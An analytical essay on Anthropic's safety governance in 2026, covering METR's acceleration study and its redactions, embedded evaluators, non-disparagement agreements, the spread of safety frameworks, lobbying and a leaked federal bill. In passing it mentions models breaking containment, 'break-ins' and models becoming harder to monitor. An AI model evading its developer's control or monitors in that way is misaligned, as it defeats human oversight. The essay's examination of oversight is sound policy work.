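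METR also saw a private version of the August report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The trend may have been less clear to Anthropic in August than in October, since it hadn't yet finished training Models 3 and 4. But METR's criticism concerned what was already happening in August. The error also made Anthropic look better, as did the errors in its first account of the break-ins.

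Whether the pace has doubled matters because Anthropic's scaling policy includes a threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply only above the policy's threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the study and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In its formal review of the August report, METR was more guarded and called it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold.

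The answer depends partly on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI caused. If AI caused 80% of the increase, METR's central estimate implies that AI alone raised the rate of progress to:

1 + 80% × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the earlier rate

That is less than a doubling, so METR's main figures don't clearly contradict Anthropic's September finding. But AI's part would be a doubling if the total were 2.25, and METR's interval extends to 2.8, so the evidence is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the threshold exists to give people time to prepare, Anthropic should act as though it has crossed it, because waiting for a precise measurement would use up that time.

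Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement in full. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

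Anthropic will therefore judge for itself whether it has crossed the line, though METR can publicly disagree. The 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out targets the cause METR identified, but would do little if older models speed up research nearly as much as the newest one.

### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms which findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

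Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had warned against this kind of arrangement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that talk of auditors "verifying" safety was premature, because companies don't make standard claims that an auditor can confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An accountant can give a useful opinion without disclosing a client's records because other accountants know which rules the opinion is based on. AI evaluators have no such rules, and Cotra thinks the field can't develop them if the evidence stays secret.

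McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason deserves weight, because if METR had published exactly which uses of AI saved the most time, other developers would have copied them, and the study would have increased the danger it was measuring. But the same reason could justify redacting nearly everything interesting about how a frontier developer works, so outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

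Anthropic could answer this objection by showing the full report to people who don't build AI. Zvi suggests that Congress obtain it, by subpoena if necessary. A government institute with experience testing models could also read it in confidence and say whether it agreed with METR. The public would then have two independent judgements to rely on instead of one, though it still wouldn't see the evidence.

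### Evaluators with desks

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has accepted tighter limits on its redactions for them. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR almost the same access as an employee. The acceleration study had started earlier, under the older terms.

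Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the exceptions to this access as customer data, communications protected by legal privilege, and details of model architecture. Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings and has defined in advance what it may redact. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

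These terms are much better than those of the acceleration study, though the exception for architecture could matter. If Anthropic adopted a looped design like Astra's, an evaluator who couldn't be told about it might notice that a model had become harder to monitor without learning why.

Six people also can't watch everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He compares them unfavourably with the rotating teams of examiners at large banks, an analogy Anthropic itself had used. If each of the six read 100 transcripts a day, they would need about 2,200 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched for break-ins, so they have to rely on automated searches, and probably on Anthropic's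 own tools. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

Bank examiners also have the advantage that the law requires banks to admit them, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission. METR has some protection because the public would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh report. But that offers little protection if staff gradually become less cooperative, answering questions later and less fully.

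The choice of evaluators is also open to dispute. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access and tokens (free use of the models) from companies. It uses these for its own research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing them wouldn't bankrupt METR, but it would make its work much harder.

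Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic has also chosen, is harder to judge. In December 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it hardly depends on Anthropic for survival. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damning report on a partner's main product would hurt that business. It can supply far more people than METR and has experience of checking whether large organisations follow their procedures. It is therefore a reasonable choice for checking whether Anthropic restricts access to model weights as promised, but a poor one for judging whether Claude is safe enough to release.

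If developers pay the evaluators they choose, lenient evaluators will get more business. Donations avoid that problem, but donors may be able to support only six people at each company. A levy on every developer, with someone else assigning the evaluators, would deal with both problems. The pledges so far don't include such an arrangement, and neither does the White House accord, under which companies choose their own outside auditors or evaluators.

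### Paying for silence

Employees already know much of what an embedded evaluator has to discover, but they may not be free to talk about it. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth.

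Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the agreement, though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the story appeared, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to do so. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

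Few former employees criticised OpenAI before May 2024, but their silence was almost no evidence of safety, because their non-disparagement agreements would probably have kept them quiet whatever they had seen. Outsiders did not know about the agreements, so they might reasonably have found the silence reassuring.

In July 2024, McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements at Anthropic, like those at OpenAI, had included promises not to criticise the company, though never as a condition of keeping vested equity. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company was removing the terms and wouldn't enforce old ones. Anthropic deserves some credit for doing so, but it acted only after the scandal at OpenAI had made people look for similar clauses elsewhere.

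In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using such agreements, to set up anonymous ways to report dangers to the board and regulators, to let staff criticise them openly, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter contained no new information about the safety of any model, but the anonymous signatures were evidence that signatories really feared reprisals.

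### Resignations and dismissals

A resignation can show that someone sincerely believes a company is dangerous, especially if they give up a lot, but it doesn't show that they are right. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign made it very hard to argue that he had invented his concerns for attention. But his judgement about how OpenAI would behave in a future crisis was a forecast, and colleagues with the same information stayed.

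Testimony about facts is easier to assess. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders can't easily settle whether the remark about products was fair. The claim about computing power is more useful because OpenAI could have disproved it by publishing the figures. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so readers have some reason to be cautious about his opinion of a rival, but the move hardly affects a claim that could be checked against company records.

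Dismissals are the hardest to interpret, because each side has an obvious reason to give a self-serving account. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in April 2024 and said he had leaked information. He replied that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said the company had told him that his memo to the board about weak security was the reason he was fired rather than just warned. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

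Both accounts could be partly true. Aschenbrenner may have broken a rule that many people at OpenAI broke, and the company may have enforced it against him because he had become a nuisance. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI treated other people who shared similar documents, and only the company has that information. Whatever the reason for the firing, colleagues who believe his version will be more hesitant to write to the board.

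### Who speaks and who stays

Staff who speak in public are not a representative sample. People with strong complaints are more likely to resign, and a reporter is more likely to call someone who resigned in protest than someone who left for a better salary. A company with thousands of employees will almost certainly have a few who think it is reckless, even if it is run well. Critical statements from ten people are stronger evidence at a company with 100 safety researchers than at one with 1,000, and stronger still if the ten worked on different teams and independently describe the same events.

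Resignations also distort staff surveys. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are seriously worried about its safety practices. Half of those 200 leave, and the company replaces them with people who aren't worried. The next survey will show that concern has fallen from 20% to 10%, although the company's practices haven't changed. Managers could sincerely cite the survey as evidence that they had dealt with the problem.

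Stock ownership makes this worse, because employees who hold shares can lose money if their warnings lower the price. A warning from someone who still has a large stake therefore deserves extra attention, while praise from that person deserves less, since they would have a reason to give it whether or not it was true.

METR's study is a rare check on insiders' public claims. Employees and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had said for months that AI was speeding up their own research, and many outsiders dismissed this as marketing. METR was sceptical at first but mostly came to agree after looking at the data. The staff were right about the direction of the trend, but the polls that put the gain at twelvefold were a very poor guide to its size. It would be reasonable to treat the staff's other warnings as good evidence that something is happening but weak evidence of how much.

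Embedded evaluators could also interview staff who are neither leaving nor trying to influence the public, and ask the same questions in every team. METR's 15 or so interviews at Anthropic were a start, but they covered a fixed set of topics and left out the most sensitive ones. Employees will be frank only if they trust that nothing they say will get back to their managers, which is hard to guarantee when the evaluator uses a company laptop.

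## Effects on other developers and on law

The "race to the top" is a claim about Anthropic's influence on decisions made outside the company. Even with access to every document at Anthropic, an evaluator wouldn't learn why OpenAI published a safety framework or why California made such frameworks compulsory. If the claim is right, Anthropic lowers the risk even when a rival leads, which can settle the break-even calculation in its favour. If rivals and lawmakers would have done the same things anyway, Anthropic's main effect on them has been to add competition.

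### Telling influence from a common cause

Suppose a second town hires a crossing warden a year after the first. Its council may have copied its neighbour, or a national road safety campaign may have persuaded both. For AI developers, four observations would favour copying:

- A rival adopts a practice soon after Anthropic does, and before anyone else asks for it.
- The rival's document repeats arbitrary details that two authors would be unlikely to choose independently.
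- People at the rival say they were responding to Anthropic, ideally in records they didn't write for the public.
- The practice spreads where no government was pressing for it.

Each can mislead. Similar wording may come from an adviser both companies used, for example, and praising a competitor in public costs little.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, but METR introduced the concept, in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he worked with METR that year to develop and pitch it, so a shared adviser was involved from the start.

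Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic.

Meanwhile, before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The first area in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as models improve. The name closely resembles that of Anthropic's policy, so British officials may have taken the idea from Anthropic or METR. If so, some of the government pressure was an effect of the first framework.

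Of the seven companies, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined Anthropic in publishing a full framework by the Seoul summit in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in 2025, and Inflection never published one. All seven had received the same request, so the request can't explain the difference. OpenAI and Google DeepMind competed most directly with Anthropic for safety researchers, which fits Amodei's account of how recruitment spreads good practices. But they also had some of the most capable models and many employees who already worried about catastrophe, so they might have published before the others even without Anthropic.

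For the other nine companies, government pressure is the better explanation. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Meta published its framework on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit began, according to the Longterm Wiki. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update found that companies had announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025.

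Not every developer that pledged to a government to publish a framework did so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that hadn't published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign, hadn't published frameworks by mid-2026 either.

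The Seoul pledge asked companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, plan safeguards, and not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The presence of these elements in Meta's framework is therefore little evidence that Meta copied Anthropic. The pledge let companies choose which dangers to cover, so those choices are better evidence of influence. Six of the twelve frameworks cover AI that automates AI research, a much less obvious danger than biological weapons. Here too, rivals may have learned from METR rather than Anthropic. None of the other leading developers adopted Anthropic's system of AI Safety Levels.

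Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to introduce their frameworks sooner, and it gave governments a workable model to cite. It was probably not the main cause of what other developers and governments did beyond that.

### What rivals didn't copy

Rivals have been slower to copy expensive practices. Anthropic says that some companies now use biological weapons filters similar to its own, but Amodei says rivals' filters are looser. If so, those companies have copied the practice without accepting the same cost. As far as he knows, none of them has followed Anthropic in refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

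Rivals don't reliably adopt Anthropic's political positions either. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Google and OpenAI signed, although they too make money by keeping their best models closed.

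Risk reports are a newer test of whether other developers adopt a practice. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier developer explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with its models, and they hoped others would start. If others do, it will be hard to know why, because California's law already calls for companies to give the state similar information every quarter.

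A developer can raise standards without relying on its rivals' goodwill. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, others can't easily claim that it is impractical. This supports having a careful developer somewhere in the industry, but it is a weaker argument for having one at the frontier, because a smaller company can also show that an audit or a whistleblowing channel works. Being at the frontier matters more for measures that become expensive only when a model is very capable, but rivals have copied those measures least.

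### Weaker clauses spread too

Developers may copy each other's bad practices as well as the good ones. The clearest example is the clause that lets a company relax its safeguards in response to its rivals' actions.

| Date | Document | When the company may do less |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | METR's introduction to the idea | Others' work poses unacceptable risk, and the company has exhausted other ways to prevent it |
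| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's version 2.0 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 2.0 | Other developers don't adopt similar safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's version 2 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

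The timing is at least as consistent with copying here as it is for the frameworks themselves. Anthropic widened its exception four months before Google DeepMind added one and six months before OpenAI did. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also indicate that they take competitors' models into account. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of frameworks because it went first should also give it some of the blame for this exception.

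Again there are other explanations. All these companies faced growing competition, and METR had recommended an exception from the beginning. But METR's version was harder to use, because a company invoking it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement but not that admission.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed its pause commitment, and Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The removal can't explain the clauses Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added a year earlier. In the same revision, Anthropic also promised a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and the cost is comparable. If every developer made that promise, one company's cheap improvements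 would soon spread to the others, but expensive ones might not.

### From voluntary practice to state law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The table compares what METR found in the twelve voluntary frameworks with the subjects SB 53 requires companies to address.

| Practice | Frameworks that include it | Required subject under SB 53? |
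|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | Yes |
| Oversight of the policy | 12 | Yes |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | No |

California requires most of the safety practices that are common among developers, but not the ones that could stop a model's release. When a company decides whether to release a model, it must consider whether its safeguards are adequate. It doesn't have to say in advance what would make it delay the release, and it chooses its own thresholds.

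New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has added its own safeguards with SB 315. The European Union's code of practice goes further than California's law in one respect, because companies that sign it must define at least one measurable level of risk that their model hasn't yet reached. This requirement resembles Anthropic's abandoned promise to define the next safety level, so a voluntary promise can survive in a code of practice after the company that made it has dropped it.

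Karnofsky says that one aim of the early policies was to create a testbed for regulation, because lawmakers can more easily require what major developers already do. The pattern in the table fits that theory. Anthropic says its policy helped to inform the laws in California, New York and Europe. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, David Sacks, an opponent of the company who was then the White House's adviser on AI, called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Sacks had no wish to flatter Anthropic, but he had a reason to exaggerate its influence, since state laws are easier to dismiss if they look like the work of one company's lobbyists.

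### What the developers lobbied for

Anthropic's lobbying has been friendlier to regulation than its main rivals', though less so than its warnings about AI would suggest. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state act against a developer before anyone was harmed. Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove most of that power and focus the bill on companies that had caused a catastrophe. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

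Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next year. OpenAI asked the governor to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed up to the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic was more critical of New York's bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder, warned in 2025 that large fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies, although the version he was discussing applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on computing power for training.

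The lobbying that most hurt Anthropic politically that year was in Washington. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company was urging members of Congress to vote against a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. White House staff working on AI came to see Anthropic as an obstacle. A developer interested only in revenue would have had good reason to stay on better terms with the administration.

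Meta put $65 million into politics ahead of the 2026 midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million. Zvi describes the money as aimed against regulation, and takes the withdrawal as a sign that the politics had shifted towards safety. Another sign is a lawsuit in which eight states are asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. The Hugging Face breach is much more likely to have caused this shift than any example Anthropic set.

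### The leaked federal bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if the danger was imminent and very large. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

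The bill would require developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and admit independent evaluators. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. In return, the bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects mainly that the draft appears to prevent states from suspending a dangerous model while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. By his reading, the judge would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer and others, but the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Calvin concludes that the draft would leave the country less protected than it is under existing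 law.

Other critics compared Anthropic's draft with a bill already before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated a proposal in June that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the proposal also required licensed auditors to inspect the largest developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Their later version, the FRONTIER Act, lets the government halt dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker on emergency shutdowns and gives officials almost no power to write new rules. It also doesn't require auditors to have a government licence, so he expects them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

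Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered. He thinks its provisions on auditors' access to information improve on the FRONTIER Act. He adds that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers, for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to fear this. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, the administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June.

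The possibility that a president will misuse federal power is a good reason to let courts review a shutdown quickly and to leave states some power to act. Anthropic's June policy framework said Congress shouldn't override state law unless it sets federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, points out that the draft federal law is weaker than that framework and, in places, weaker than the state laws it would replace.

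Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft does respond to the summer's incidents. It lets a court stop a company's internal use of a model, and it requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. He said Anthropic was working on ways to stop developers from choosing evaluators for their leniency, and would explore how government could adjust the pace of the whole industry. Zvi welcomed the court's power over internal use but considered the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

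The bill also provides an example of good evidence of copying. SB 53, the June proposal in Congress and Anthropic's draft all set the threshold at $1 billion or 50 people. Separate drafters would be unlikely to choose the same two numbers independently, and Cimino confirmed that Anthropic took them from California law. The voluntary frameworks share no detail that distinctive.

### The call to slow down

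In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow the growth of capabilities, which directly tested whether rivals follow Anthropic. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all expressed support, while Zuckerberg implied that a general slowdown wasn't needed. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is among the best evidence for the race to the top, because it came quickly, concerned the same unusual practice, and wasn't required by law. But OpenAI was under intense pressure after the Hugging Face breach and might have accepted outside inspectors soon anyway.

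The companies did much less about pace. Anthropic postponed one training run but didn't announce this until 30 November. OpenAI's September pause and cancelled release were responses to its own models' behaviour, not part of any agreement with competitors. Musk named no policy for xAI.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how fast anyone trains models. President Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces", so the companies could get his support for audits but not for a slower pace.

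The sequence fits what happened with the frameworks. Rivals accepted outside review, which they could adopt without falling behind, but none visibly slowed down because Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's postponed training run is a better test than the essay because the company has now slowed down first. If a competitor lengthens its own schedule in early 2027 and cites Anthropic's decision, that would be the first clear case of restraint spreading by example.

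### Whether Anthropic speeds up its rivals

The most direct evidence of acceleration concerns a product Anthropic held back. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one, ChatGPT, within weeks. Anthropic had kept Claude private in the hope of avoiding a race. If the report is right, it helped start one anyway, because rumours of an unreleased product were enough to make a rival hurry.

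Other episodes suggest that the race would continue without Anthropic. On 14 November 2024 a Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI took it back six days later with a new version of GPT-4o, and Google regained it the next day.

By themselves, close release dates are weak evidence that one developer is responding to another. In 2026 Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after the second. If OpenAI had chosen its date at random within a 48-day cycle, it would have had about a 17% chance of releasing within eight days after an Anthropic model. With several developers each releasing several models a year, some releases will almost certainly fall close together by chance.

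Release dates are also weak evidence of how fast the underlying research is moving. A company that launches a finished model a week early to spoil a rival's announcement has advanced AI by a week at most. It matters far more if investors pay for a bigger data centre, or a board starts the next training run sooner, because of a rival's success. Those decisions are private, and so is most of the evidence about how Anthropic's own accelerating research affects its competitors' plans.

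### A comparison that could isolate one company's effect

No existing data separate Anthropic's influence from everything else that happened to the industry at the same time. There are only a handful of frontier developers. They hire from the same pool and hear from the same advisers, and governments usually approach them together.

Researchers could do better by listing the practices that METR and similar advisers recommended in a given year, then recording which ones Anthropic adopted early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic adopted 10 of 20 recommended practices, and that over the next two years its rivals adopted six of those ten but only four of the others. Because the same advisers recommended all 20, the difference of 20 percentage points would be a first estimate of Anthropic's influence. That estimate would be too high if Anthropic had picked the easy practices, so researchers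 would need to compare ones of similar difficulty. They would also need to exclude any that a government had requested.

Measuring acceleration would require knowing why companies chose their launch dates. Board papers and emails would show whether OpenAI moved a launch or bought more chips because of Anthropic. The states' lawsuit could bring out some of these records. Embedded evaluators could also ask to see how a company's training schedule changed after each major release by a competitor.

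Even this would measure only Anthropic's influence on particular decisions. The larger question is what the industry would look like if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, which no one can observe.
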